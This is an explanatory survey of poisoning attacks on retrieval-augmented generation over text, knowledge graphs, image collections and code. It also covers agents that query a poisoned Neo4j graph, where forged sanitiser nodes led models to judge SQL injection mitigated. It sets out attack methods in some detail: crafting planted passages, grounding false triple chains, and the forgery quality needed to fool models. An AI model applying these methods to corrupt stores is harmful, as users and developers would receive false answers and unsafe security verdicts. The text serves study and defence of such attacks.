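# Poisoning retrieval from knowledge graphs, image-text collections and code

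## How retrieval over text, graphs, images and code works, and how it is poisoned

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using material retrieved from an outside store. Without retrieval, the model relies on its training, which ends at some date and has gaps in specialised fields, and it sometimes states false information as fact. A RAG system adds a store of articles, records, pictures or program code, and a retriever that selects material from it for each question. The language model that writes the answer is called the generator. Bing, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews all work this way.

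*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks who the chief executive of OpenAI is. The store holds millions of passages from Wikipedia, including one about Tim Cook taking over at Apple in 2011 and one about Sam Altman leading OpenAI since 2019. The retriever picks the passage about Altman, the system places it beside the question, and the generator answers "Sam Altman". This basic system does not check the passage against anything else. If somebody has added a passage in which Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and the retriever picks it, the generator will probably name Cook. Poisoning means adding or changing material in the store so that later answers are wrong or harmful, and the attacker does not need to alter the model to do it.

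### What the four stores hold

Most retrievers find their material by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar lists. Before any question arrives, the system cuts its documents into chunks, short stretches of text, and computes an embedding for each. When a question $Q$ comes in, the retriever embeds it as well and gives every chunk $T$ a score:

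$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the networks that embed questions and chunks (sometimes one network does both), and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is usually the dot product of the two lists or their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Similarity search picks the $k$ chunks with the highest scores, where $k$ is often five, and passes them to the generator. The score measures whether a chunk is about the same thing as the question, not whether the chunk is true, and most of what follows depends on this.

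A knowledge graph holds triples instead of chunks, and each triple states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, use the pair "Cardiff, located in, Wales" and "Wales, contained in, United Kingdom". A system can combine the two to conclude that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom, which neither triple states. Graph retrieval therefore often looks for a chain of triples or a small connected piece of the graph. Some retrievers embed the triples and search them by similarity. Others have a language model propose a sequence of relations ("located in", then "contained in") and follow it outward from the entity in the question. In most designs the system then writes the triples out as text for the generator. People or import scripts enter the triples in a curated graph such as Wikidata, while a language model extracts them from documents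 in a graph built from text.

Retrieval from collections of captioned images also uses similarity search. A network embeds images and sentences so that they can be compared. In the pipeline in *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), the retriever compares the user's written question only with the image embeddings, and each caption is retrieved with its image. A second model may then judge whether each candidate is relevant before the generator receives it.

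For code, the query is a programming task and the store holds snippets that earlier programmers wrote. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, study systems that give the generator such snippets as examples. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) adds that the retrieved material may also include documentation, patches and security advice. The generator imitates what it receives, whereas a question-answering system would report it. Lin and colleagues give the example of `gets`, an insecure function for reading input in C. If the retrieved snippet uses `gets`, the new program may well use it too, and the harm is then insecure code rather than a false answer to a question.

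### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

Researchers worked out the attack on text stores first. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could plant meaningless strings that a retriever would fetch for many different questions, but such strings do not steer a generator towards any particular answer. *PoisonedRAG* first appeared on 12 February 2024, and the final version was published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Its lasting contribution is a pair of conditions that every planted text must meet. The text must be among the $k$ items that the retriever selects for the target question (the retrieval condition) and, once retrieved, must lead the generator to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

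The conditions can conflict, because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. If the attacker knows nothing about the retriever (the black-box setting), the first part is a copy of the target question, and the second is a short passage, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. If the attacker has the retriever's parameters (the white-box setting), an optimisation procedure adjusts the first part to raise its similarity score further. In the main tests, this worked little better than copying the question.

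Zou and colleagues tested whether both conditions matter by comparing the full attack with texts that lack one part or the other. The table gives their results on Natural Questions, a standard benchmark, with five texts planted and five retrieved per question.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were poison | Answers that matched the attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
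| A string optimised to force the answer, with no regard to retrieval | 0% | 2% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage together | 96% | 97% |

The ordinary disinformation in the third row contains no copied question, so a filter that looks for copied questions would miss it. It still reached the generator about half the time. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need more than one fact, it almost always reached the generator and succeeded on every target.

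The full black-box attack succeeded on 97% of targets on Natural Questions (2.7 million clean texts in the store), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents (8.8 million). It still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets with a larger store of 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. The retriever fetched planted texts for 0.3% of untargeted questions, and none of the answers to those questions changed, so wrong answers elsewhere did not expose the attack.

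The attack's success did depend on what else was retrieved with the poison. Success rose with the number of planted texts until they could fill all five places, and it fell when the system retrieved many more texts than the attacker had planted. Even with fifty retrieved texts, five of them poison, the attack still worked on 41% of HotpotQA targets. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) reran the black-box attack on Natural Questions and got 62%, down from 97%. They attributed the drop to the language model, which is not wholly convincing, since all eight models in the original tests gave 88% or more, and the rerun also used different questions and scoring. The comparison within the rerun is more telling. When Zhang and colleagues added further correct texts to the same store, success fell from 62% to 11%, and to 3% with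 a larger addition. In the original benchmark, the retriever finds only one correct text for most questions, so five planted texts outnumber the correct ones.

The baseline attack success rate for text is therefore close to 100% when the correct answer appears once in the store, and far lower when it appears many times. These rates are for one attack method. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced another, CorruptRAG, which aims to succeed with a single planted text per question. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, its better variant reached 88% on the original store, and 50% and 20% on the two enriched ones. Repeating the correct answer still reduces CorruptRAG's success, but by less than it does for the first method.

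Both conditions also apply to the other stores, but the attacker meets them differently in each. A false triple has to lie on a path that the retriever follows from the entity in the question, and its object has to be the right type, since a person's name is not a plausible answer to a question that asks for a country. An image's embedding has to be close to the question's, because in Ha and colleagues' pipeline a false caption alone cannot get the image retrieved. A code snippet has to resemble the task, and the generator then has to copy the flaw along with the rest of the code.

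### Where the attacker writes

An attacker can poison a store by writing to a source that the system later collects and indexes, or by writing to the store itself. Papers on the subject do not always distinguish between the two.

Attackers usually poison text through its source. Zou and colleagues mention false news stories, malicious websites and edits to Wikipedia, and they cite a conservative estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An employee with access to a company's private store could write to it directly. Graphs built from text can be poisoned through that text. In *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds documents to the collection from which the system builds its graph, and can neither edit the graph nor see it.

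Attackers can write directly to some curated graphs, such as Wikidata, which lets its users add facts. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the whole graph and insert triples but can't edit or delete them, because many graphs require further permissions for that. Their attacker also uses only entities and relations already in the graph, because new ones would be easier to spot. For images, Ha and colleagues suggest a dishonest seller who uploads a doctored product picture or caption to a shop whose assistant recommends goods from the catalogue. Whether this poisons a source or the data store itself depends on how the shop built its assistant. Attackers can poison code retrieval through a public repository. Lin and colleagues point out that an attacker who reads a project's published requirements or follows its code reviews can guess what its developers will soon ask for. An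 attacker without such knowledge can plant flawed versions of common functions.

The difference between writing to the store and writing to a source it indexes matters to the extent that indexing changes the material. A triple that an attacker writes into a graph stays exactly as written until someone removes it. A snippet or picture from a public source usually reaches the store much as its author left it, so writing to the source is nearly as effective as writing to the store. When a graph is built from text, a language model extracts some of the claims in the planted document and rewords them, and the attacker has no control over the result.

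### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, which is the fraction of attacked queries on which the attack succeeds. The definition of success depends on the attack. Liang and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful when the system gives the answer the attacker chose, and an untargeted attack as successful when the answer differs from the true one. The budget is the amount of poison the attacker adds, measured in passages, triples, images or snippets.

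Suppose an attacker picks 100 questions and plants five passages for each, a budget of five per question and 500 in total. The system then gives the attacker's answer to 40 questions, both the attacker's answer and the true one to 10, and some other wrong answer to 15. It declines to answer 10 and answers 25 correctly. The attack success rate is 50% if any mention of the attacker's answer counts, and 40% if the true answer must also be missing. For an untargeted attack, the rate is 55%, or 65% if a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

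Studies define a successful attack differently. Zou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the response. They checked this rule against human judgement and found similar success rates (with GPT-4 as the generator, 97% by the rule and 92% by human judgement). Yingyan He's 2026 thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, also requires that the correct value be absent and that the system has not refused. The thesis reports a PoisonedRAG-style attack on a system that answers questions about British building rules, run on two halves of a set of 150 questions. With five passages per question, the success rates under this stricter rule are 22% and 27%. The same answers score 60% and 62% on what the thesis calls disruption, which requires only that the correct value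 be missing. Nearly all the planted passages appeared among the references that the answers cited, so the retrieval condition held throughout, and the difference between the scores comes entirely from how the generator's answers are counted.

Untargeted success rates also do not start from zero. Without any attack, the system of Zou and colleagues answered 70% of its target questions on Natural Questions correctly. An untargeted attack on those questions would therefore show a success rate of about 30% even if it had no effect, unless the experimenters excluded the questions the system already got wrong.

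Studies measure attacks differently depending on what the system retrieves. Questions to a knowledge graph often have several right answers, and a system may return a list that mixes true and false entries. Zhao and colleagues therefore drop the attack success rate and measure, among other things, what share of the list is false and whether a false entry comes first. Lin and colleagues report the share of generated programs that contain a vulnerability, which is up to 48% after one planted example and includes any flaws the model would have written without the attack. The amount of poisoned data is also hard to compare across studies, because triples and image-text pairs have no common unit. Zhao and colleagues allow twenty triples per question, while one of the attacks by Ha and colleagues uses a single image-text pair against all queries.

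A rate of 97% for text and 48% for code does not show that code is half as easy to poison. A fair comparison keeps the questions and the scoring fixed and changes only the store. Liang and colleagues did this when they ran PoisonedRAG against an ordinary text store and two graphs built from text, and the attack did worse on the graphs. They then designed an attack specifically for graphs, which succeeded on up to 98% of queries. The way these graphs are built and stored may explain both results. A planted claim has to survive extraction before it can enter the graph, while an ordinary store holds text chunks without that step. But GraphRAG retrieves entities, relations and written summaries as well as chunks, and a false claim that survives extraction may end up in any of them.

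## False triples written directly into a knowledge graph

A false triple written directly into a curated graph does not have to pass through extraction, but it still has to meet the retrieval and generation conditions while the true triples remain in the graph. Zhao and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether false triples can do this.

### From a question to a handful of triples

Suppose a user asks what currency people use in the country where the Velden Observatory stands. (This example is invented.) The system first finds the topic entity, the entity in the graph that the question names, which is the observatory. It then needs a relation path, a sequence of relations that leads from the topic entity to an answer, such as "located in" followed by "currency". Tracing that path through the graph, which researchers call grounding it, yields the triples "Velden Observatory, located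 in, Marovia" and "Marovia, currency, Marovian crown". The system copies them into the prompt, and the generator answers "the Marovian crown". Each relation is one hop, so this is a two-hop question.

Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems that find triples in different ways. In RoG, a language model fine-tuned on the graph proposes relation paths, the system finds matching paths in the graph, and the same model reads them and answers. GCR restricts a small graph-trained model to generating paths that exist around the topic entity, each with a candidate answer, and a general-purpose model then chooses the final answer. SubgraphRAG scores each triple separately by its meaning and its position relative to the topic entity. G-retriever searches for entities and relations by embedding similarity, joins the best matches into a connected subgraph, and gives the generator a vector that another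 network computes from that subgraph.

### Building a false chain

The attacker, who knows the question but not its correct answer, first asks GPT-4 for plausible but wrong names. The attacker then matches these names to entities already in the graph, repeating the request until there are five matches. In the observatory example, one match might be the Ostrian florin, the currency of another country.

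Next, the attacker predicts which relation paths the system will follow. Zhao and colleagues use RoG's own fine-tuned model for this, which is public. Its training pairs questions with the shortest relation paths between topic entity and correct answer, and raises the probability of each such path $w = (r_1, \dots, r_l)$ given the question $q$:

$$P(w \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{l} P(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}, q)$$

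Say the model returns two paths for the observatory: "located in, currency" and "operated by, currency".

The attacker now grounds each path except for its last relation. The first $l-1$ relations lead from the topic entity to some entity $e_{l-1}$, and the attacker adds the triple $(e_{l-1}, r_l, \hat{a})$, where $\hat{a}$ is the wrong answer. The first path leads to Marovia, so the attacker adds "Marovia, currency, Ostrian florin", which completes a half-true chain from the observatory to the florin.

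The budget of twenty triples per question allows four for each wrong answer. Sometimes the graph has too few places to attach them. If it records no operator for the observatory, the attacker cannot ground the second path and picks a random entity as a bridge. If that entity is a footballer called Pia Lund, the attacker adds "Velden Observatory, operated by, Pia Lund" and "Pia Lund, currency, Ostrian florin". A retriever that only matches relations will follow these triples, even though no human reader would believe them and a schema constraint on what may have a currency would reject the second.

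The false triple about Marovia also lies on the path of every other question about Marovian money. The experiments could not measure how one false triple affects other questions, because each question came with its own extract of the graph.

### What twenty triples did

The questions came from two standard benchmarks, WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP) and the harder Complex WebQuestions (CWQ). WebQSP has 1,628 test questions that need one or two hops. CWQ has 3,531, a fifth of which need three or more. Both benchmarks use Freebase, an open knowledge graph that Google once ran. Each question's extract contained about 4,200 triples from around the topic entity, so the poisoned triples made up less than 0.5% of it.

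The table gives the results on WebQSP as percentages. F1 combines precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the system returns. Exact match requires the returned list to be identical to the correct one.

| System | F1, clean | F1, poisoned | Exact match, clean | Exact match, poisoned | A planted answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
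| RoG | 70 | 38 | 46 | 9 | 43 |
| SubgraphRAG | 67 | 50 | 51 | 28 | 19 |
| GCR | 71 | 64 | 44 | 35 | 14 |
| G-retriever | 52 | 46 | 32 | 26 | 15 |

Twenty randomly corrupted triples about the topic entity did far less damage, lowering RoG's F1 by three points and the others' by one point or less.

Zhao and colleagues infer from RoG's drop in exact match that the attack corrupted about 81% of the questions the system had answered correctly. That figure makes the damage sound more complete than it was, because nearly half the WebQSP questions have several correct answers, and adding one false entry to a perfect list is enough to lose the match. RoG still returned at least one correct answer to 76% of the questions, down from 86% before the attack. Its recall fell from 76% to 64%, while its precision fell from 74% to 34%. The attack mostly mixed false answers in with true ones. This fell short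 of the stated aim of producing outputs with no correct answer, though a list in which two out of three entries are wrong is still of little use.

Poisoning hurt RoG much more than the other systems, and the results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this was due more to its retrieval than to its generator. They point to the generator, which was trained on graphs and gave the best answers on a clean graph but lost the most on a poisoned one. However, when they kept RoG's retrieved triples and changed only the generator, GPT-3.5 lost 36% of its F1 score and GPT-4 lost 39%, not much less than the 46% that the original model lost. The same GPT-3.5 lost 25% in SubgraphRAG and only 10% in GCR, though this comparison is rough because the prompts differ between the systems. The attacker had predicted RoG's paths with RoG's own model, and so had a good idea of where RoG would look. The attack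 is therefore "black-box" only in a loose sense, and an attacker who had to guess at an unpublished path model would probably do worse.

More poison did not help much. Beyond four triples per wrong answer, the results barely changed.

### Retrieved, then ignored

At least one planted triple reached the generator in over 90% of the attacked questions, but generators adopted planted answers much less consistently. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer in only about half of the cases in which it had retrieved one. When a generator gave planted answers, they usually made up a large part of its list of answers.

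One test question was about the language of the country that appointed Michelle Bachelet to office. The planted answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. RoG retrieved all five, along with the true triple for Spanish, and answered Italian, German, French and Spanish. The triples for French, Dutch and Portuguese all linked the language to Chile through the same relation, so their place in the graph cannot explain why RoG included French in its answer but left out Dutch and Portuguese.

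Part of the gap arises because the attack leaves the true triples in the graph. In the text attack of Zou and colleagues, five planted passages could fill all five places in the prompt and push the true passage out. A path retriever such as RoG's returns everything that matches the path, so it returns both "Marovian crown" and "Ostrian florin", and an attacker who can only insert triples cannot prevent that. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's prior knowledge, which lets it discard doubtful triples. Their experiment does not separate the two causes.

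A newer study, *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It tested a language model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 4,028 questions with answers in Wikidata, giving it several versions of the relevant piece of graph for each. The model chose among four options, one of which was that the information was insufficient. With the graph intact, it chose the correct answer 60.9% of the time. When a false entity replaced the correct one, so that the graph supported only the false answer, it chose the false answer 42.4% of the time. So even removing the true triple, which Zhao's attacker could not do, does not make the model follow the false one reliably.

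In a third version, Pham and colleagues kept the true path and added plausible entities of the right type, such as a country's former currency. Accuracy hardly changed, at 59.3%. This is a milder disturbance than the attack on Marovia, because the added entity is attached through a different relation from the one in the question. No version of the benchmark places a true and a false object under the same relation, as an attacker who can only insert triples would.

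The benchmark counts following a swapped graph as success, since it measures whether a model uses the evidence it is given. If the graph is poisoned, following it is a failure. One of the tested systems skipped the graph whenever it predicted that the model could answer unaided. It chose the false answer only 32.7% of the time and lost little accuracy on intact graphs, where it scored 59.5%. Pham and colleagues regard this as a failure to update, but it protects against poisoning, at least for facts the model already knows. Their own method, which marks the relevant triples for the generator, raised accuracy on intact graphs by 6.3 points, but it also raised the rate of false answers on swapped graphs by 7.6 points. RoG's generator showed the same pattern, in that training that helps a model use a graph also helps it use a false one. Models have the least knowledge to fall back on when a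 graph holds private or very recent facts, which are the facts people build retrieval systems for.

### Earlier attacks aimed at learned vectors

Researchers were poisoning knowledge graphs years before language models read them. They attacked knowledge graph embeddings, the vectors that a model learns for each entity and relation from the triples in the graph. In TransE, a simple and widely used version, training pushes the vectors of a true triple towards $\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{t}$, so that the subject's vector plus the relation's vector lands near the object's. The model can then predict missing facts by finding entities whose vectors are near $\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r}$.

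Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, set out to make chosen facts look implausible to such models. If $f$ is the model's plausibility score, the score of the target fact falls fastest when its subject vector moves by

$$\boldsymbol{\epsilon}^* = -\epsilon \, \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{t})}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The attacker cannot move the vector directly, but can add facts that would be plausible if it had already moved. Each candidate fact, with relation $\mathbf{r}_j$ and object $\mathbf{t}_j$, gets the score

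$$\eta^+ = \lambda_2 f(\mathbf{h} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}^*, \mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{t}_j) - \lambda_3 f(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{r}_j, \mathbf{t}_j)$$

with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ as weights. The attacker inserts the highest-scoring facts, and the next round of training drags the vector along. On a graph of English words, six insertions per target lowered the share of target facts that TransE ranked in its top ten from 70% to 53%. Deleting a single well-chosen fact lowered it to 26%. On a denser extract of Freebase, eight insertions only brought it from 49% to 42%, because each entity there has more true facts to hold its vector in place. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, later got stronger results by planting facts that make a decoy more plausible than the target.

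Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, moved on to questions with several conditions, such as how to counter malware that targets a particular piece of software and also launches denial-of-service attacks. The systems they attacked compute a vector for the whole question, one relation at a time, and return the entities nearest to it. Their attack, ROAR, requires a partial copy of the graph, on which the attacker trains a substitute system. The attacker then finds vectors that would lead the system to give the chosen answer to every question with a certain pattern, and searches for facts likely to produce those vectors. Each fact must use a relation that already occurs between the two kinds of entity it connects.

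On questions about medical treatment, planted facts alone raised the share of questions with the attacker's chosen answer in the top five from 10% to 86%. The headline figure of 97% also requires misleading evidence in the user's question. This combined attack needed only 50 to 100 planted facts, and 200 did worse, apparently because facts chosen one at a time interfere with each other. Xi and colleagues also tried discarding the facts that fitted their surroundings worst. Removing 30% of the graph weakened the attack, but it also cut the share of ordinary questions about software vulnerabilities with a correct answer in the top five from 100% to 72%.

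These attacks select facts for their effect on training. An attacker may plant a fact about a distant entity because it moves some vector in a useful direction, even if a person reading it would conclude nothing about the target. A language model that reads triples as text never computes those vectors. A planted triple can influence it only by meeting the retrieval and generation conditions, and facts chosen for their effect on vectors may meet neither. G-retriever does search by embedding, but a sentence encoder computes each embedding from the wording of an entity or relation, so adding a triple does not change the other embeddings. Defences that look for odd positions in the learned space also have nothing to examine, as Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) note in *Oracle Poisoning* for AI agents that query a graph directly.

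The newer attack is also simpler to carry out. It requires no retraining, works as soon as the retriever can access the triples, and stops working when someone deletes them.

### Who can write to the graph, and for how long

Zhao and colleagues assumed write access and did not test it. Google had already closed Freebase, so no editor could notice the new triples. Wikidata is the obvious live target, and false triples have entered it before. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in 2017 somebody changed Bulgaria's national anthem to the pop song "Despacito", and Apple's assistant Siri repeated it to iPhone users. *Vandalism Detection in Crowdsourced Knowledge Bases* (Heindorf, 2019) describes an edit that replaced Michelle Obama with "Peter Piper" as Barack Obama's spouse. At the time, Wikidata accepted any content that fitted its data format.

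Vandalism makes up a small share of Wikidata's many edits. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*, examined the 24 million edits people made by hand up to November 2014. Administrators and other privileged users had rolled back 103,205 of them, about 0.4%, mostly as vandalism. About 40% of the vandalism affected statements and links, and the rest mainly affected names and descriptions. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) counts 198,147 cases of vandalism in 82 million edits up to June 2016.

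Such totals include only the vandalism that somebody caught. Heindorf and colleagues also had a reviewer check 1,000 edits that nobody had flagged, and 11 turned out to be vandalism. If that rate held across all the unflagged edits, there were about 260,000 more cases, over twice as many as the administrators had rolled back. An estimate based on 11 cases is imprecise, but *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reports a similar rate using a different method. Among edits by untrusted users that nobody had reverted, it found that 1% were vandalism and 4% were damaging in some way.

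Patrollers now face about ten edits a second. With the detector that Trokhymovych and colleagues built, they could find 99% of vandalism by reviewing 29% of edits, compared with 55% for the system in use at the time. Both figures are for ordinary vandalism. The training data label an edit as bad if somebody reverted it, so a falsehood that went unnoticed counts as a good edit. The detector also considers who made the edit, and anonymous users were responsible for 86% of vandalism in the 2014 data. A false triple such as "Marovia, currency, Ostrian florin" would show the detector few signs of vandalism if it came from an established account. Triples with a random bridge entity would be easier to detect.

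How long a false triple lasts on Wikidata is poorly documented. An analysis of revert times on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track their work, leaves out reverts that took longer than 48 hours, which matter most here. The closest substitute is old and covers English Wikipedia. *Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found that half of all vandalism there disappeared within four minutes, while some subtle cases survived for months or years. A well-made false triple resembles the subtle cases. Even a triple that is removed quickly can reach other systems, because many of them work from a downloaded copy of the graph, and a copy made while the triple is present keeps it until the next update.

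The anonymous public can't edit a private graph directly, but false triples can still get in. Heindorf notes that companies import public data, including its errors, into their graphs. Xi and colleagues make the same point about computer-security graphs, which have to take in threat reports from open sources quickly to be useful. Employees may also have direct access. In the company graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues studied, every logged-in user could write to the graph because all the tools shared one database login. An outsider would also need a way to read a private graph to use the attack of Zhao and colleagues, which depends on knowing the graph's entities and relations. Xi and colleagues suggest reconstructing part of such a graph by sending it many queries, but they had not yet tried this.

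## AI agents that query a poisoned graph as a tool

The systems that Zhao and colleagues attacked find triples by a fixed procedure and pass them to the generator. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model that carries out a task in steps and can call outside programs, known as tools, at each step. If one of the tools is a graph database, the model writes its own queries and uses the results to decide what to do next.

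Neo4j, which makes a widely used graph database, provides a server that connects agents to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools. The server offers one tool that lists the kinds of node, relation and property in the graph, one that runs read queries and one that runs write queries. Suppose a developer asks what the function `processUserRequest` calls. After looking up the graph's structure, the agent might send this query in Cypher, Neo4j's query language:

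```
MATCH (f:Function {name: "processUserRequest"})-[:CALLS*]->(g:Function)
RETURN g.name, g.file
```

The query searches for every function that `processUserRequest` calls, directly or through other functions. The database returns a row for each match, and the model reads the rows as the result of its tool call.

A graph database returns every node that matches the names and relations in the query, without ranking them by similarity. If an attacker can write to the graph, a planted node is therefore easier to get retrieved than a planted passage in a text store, which has to outscore other passages. An attacker who can also read the graph can copy its naming conventions and guess what agents will ask. However, a planted node never appears if the names and relations in the query do not lead to it, even if its meaning is close to the query.

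### A function that does not exist

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call poisoning such a graph Oracle Poisoning. They tried it on a production code graph with about 42 million nodes, which records functions, classes, packages and their dependencies. In their account, a system is open to the attack if it meets five preconditions: agents query a structured store, an attacker can write to it, the store doesn't record where each entry came from, agents treat query results as true, and nothing checks the entries against the original source. They judged from public documentation that the code search product Sourcegraph, used with its assistant Cody, also meets all five, but they did not attack it.

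Of the six scenarios they designed, two involve fake software packages, one makes security events appear to go to a monitoring account that the attacker controls, and one presents insecure code as an established pattern. The other two involve SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into an input field and the program runs them.

Programs can guard against SQL injection with a sanitiser, a function that makes malicious input harmless. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues created three function nodes and linked them in a chain of calls: a handler that receives a user's request, a sanitiser called `ValidateAndSanitizeInput`, and a function that queries the database. The code contained no such sanitiser. Before the attack, the agent searched for the handler, found nothing, and replied that it could not confirm any sanitisation. After the attack, it followed the chain, found the sanitiser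 and concluded that the risk of SQL injection appeared to be mitigated. In a follow-up, the agent also searched the project's work items, which didn't mention the sanitiser. It explained the absence by saying that not all code changes are tracked in work items, and kept its conclusion.

The test was easier than a real attack would be, because the handler was also new to the graph and no genuine relation contradicted the false chain. A real attacker would want to make an existing, vulnerable function look safe. The graph would still record that this function calls the database directly, so the agent would see one path through the sanitiser and another around it. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, true and false triples likewise reach the generator together.

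### A changed property on a genuine node

In the other SQL injection scenario, the attacker changes the properties of a function already in the graph, so the graph no longer contains the correct information that would compete with the false claims. The function then appears to handle user input safely, to comply with guidance from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes security advice for web software), and to have passed a review by the security team. This attack needs no new nodes, but it requires permission to edit existing ones, which Zhao's attacker lacked.

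Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues put the false properties into prompts for GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without altering any genuine record in the production graph. All 89 valid answers accepted that the function was safe. When the prompts showed the old values beside the new ones, 88 of 89 answers still accepted it. A security fix would produce the same kind of change, so the old values gave the models little reason for suspicion. A smaller test, with ten trials per model, delivered the properties through a tool and also found a 100% acceptance rate.

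### Nine models, one yes-or-no question

The main experiment used the invented sanitiser and tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 30 trials each. The instructions described the model as a security analysis agent with access to a code graph, and required a yes or no with a brief justification. The prompt was to check the graph and determine whether SQL injection was mitigated in `processUserRequest`. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in the other 269.

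Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers accepted it with caveats, and the raters at first marked these as mixed. If only unqualified acceptances count, Sonnet's rate is 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%. Thirty successes in 30 trials are also compatible with a true rate as low as 88%.

In these trials the tool returned the three planted nodes whatever query the model wrote, so the retrieval condition was always met. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a live Neo4j database containing the poison, and the attacks succeeded at the same rates. A fake package version fooled the models in all 270 trials. The insecure code patterns fooled them in at most 20% of trials, because the models recognised the code as bad practice regardless of what the graph recorded about it.

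When the prompt asked for an analysis of the function's security instead of a yes or no, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models mostly hedged, which the yes-or-no prompt had not allowed, so the drop does not show that they spotted the forgery. The 100% acceptance rate therefore applies to an agent that has one source, must answer yes or no, and has no reason to doubt what it reads. A human analyst given the same rows might well have answered yes too, but the study did not test this.

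Even so, the results differ sharply from those of the previous attacks, in which the generators that Zhao and colleagues tested often ignored planted answers. Those generators were also given true triples and had already learned many of the public facts in question, while an agent that reads about a function in private code has neither advantage.

### How convincing the false entry has to be

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also varied the quality of the forgery, running 20 or 30 trials per model at each level. They compared delivering nodes through a tool with writing the same information into the prompt, which they call inline delivery. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the claim.

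| Planted entry | Through a tool | Inline |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious names, such as `hack_sanitize_v2` | 0% for all three | 0% for all three |
| Reasonable names, but with a flaw such as the wrong file extension | 15% to 32% | 0% for all three |
| Correct naming and a reference to OWASP | 100% for all three (Claude 80% without the mixed answers) | Claude 100%, the others 0% |
| The same, with false records of code reviews, tests and audits | 100% for all three | 100% for all three |

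The same attacker wrote the false records in the last row into the same graph, so they only look like independent confirmation. A competent imitation of a real entry was enough when it came through a tool, and anyone who can browse the graph can produce one.

GPT-5.1, which is not in the table, showed the same split as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the third level of forgery, it accepted none of the inline claims and all of those that came through a tool. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that inline tests can make a vulnerable model look safe. The warning is sound, but their other results do not show that models generally trust tool results more than inline text. In a separate inline test, GPT-5.1 accepted the claim in all 20 trials when the node names began with a prefix that marked them as a security test, and in none without it. Its rejections were hardly principled if labelling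 the nodes as a security test was enough to make it accept the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted inline claims in every version of a further experiment, and accepted fewer only when a tool returned plain text instead of JSON, a structured data format.

Later tests with other tools also gave mixed results on whether agents adopt false information more often when a tool returns it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted plausible errors in the results of web searches and calculations. Across six models, agents adopted false search results 75% of the time when a tool returned them and 77% when the user supplied them as text. For calculations, the rates were 40% and 2%. A graph lookup is closer to a search, since the model cannot work out the answer itself. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gave Claude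 Opus 5 an invented lookup task in which it could also abstain. The model adopted a false record in 57 of 60 trials when a tool returned it and in all 60 when it was in the prompt as text.

The nine models in the graph study are no longer the newest, but Yang and colleagues also tested four newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on 90 questions with corrupted search results. These four adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of the cases in which they received it. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, they still did so in 33% to 40% of cases. Because the questions were about public facts, the models could sometimes rely on what they already knew, so these results do not suggest that newer models would resist false entries about private code.

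### Warnings and second opinions

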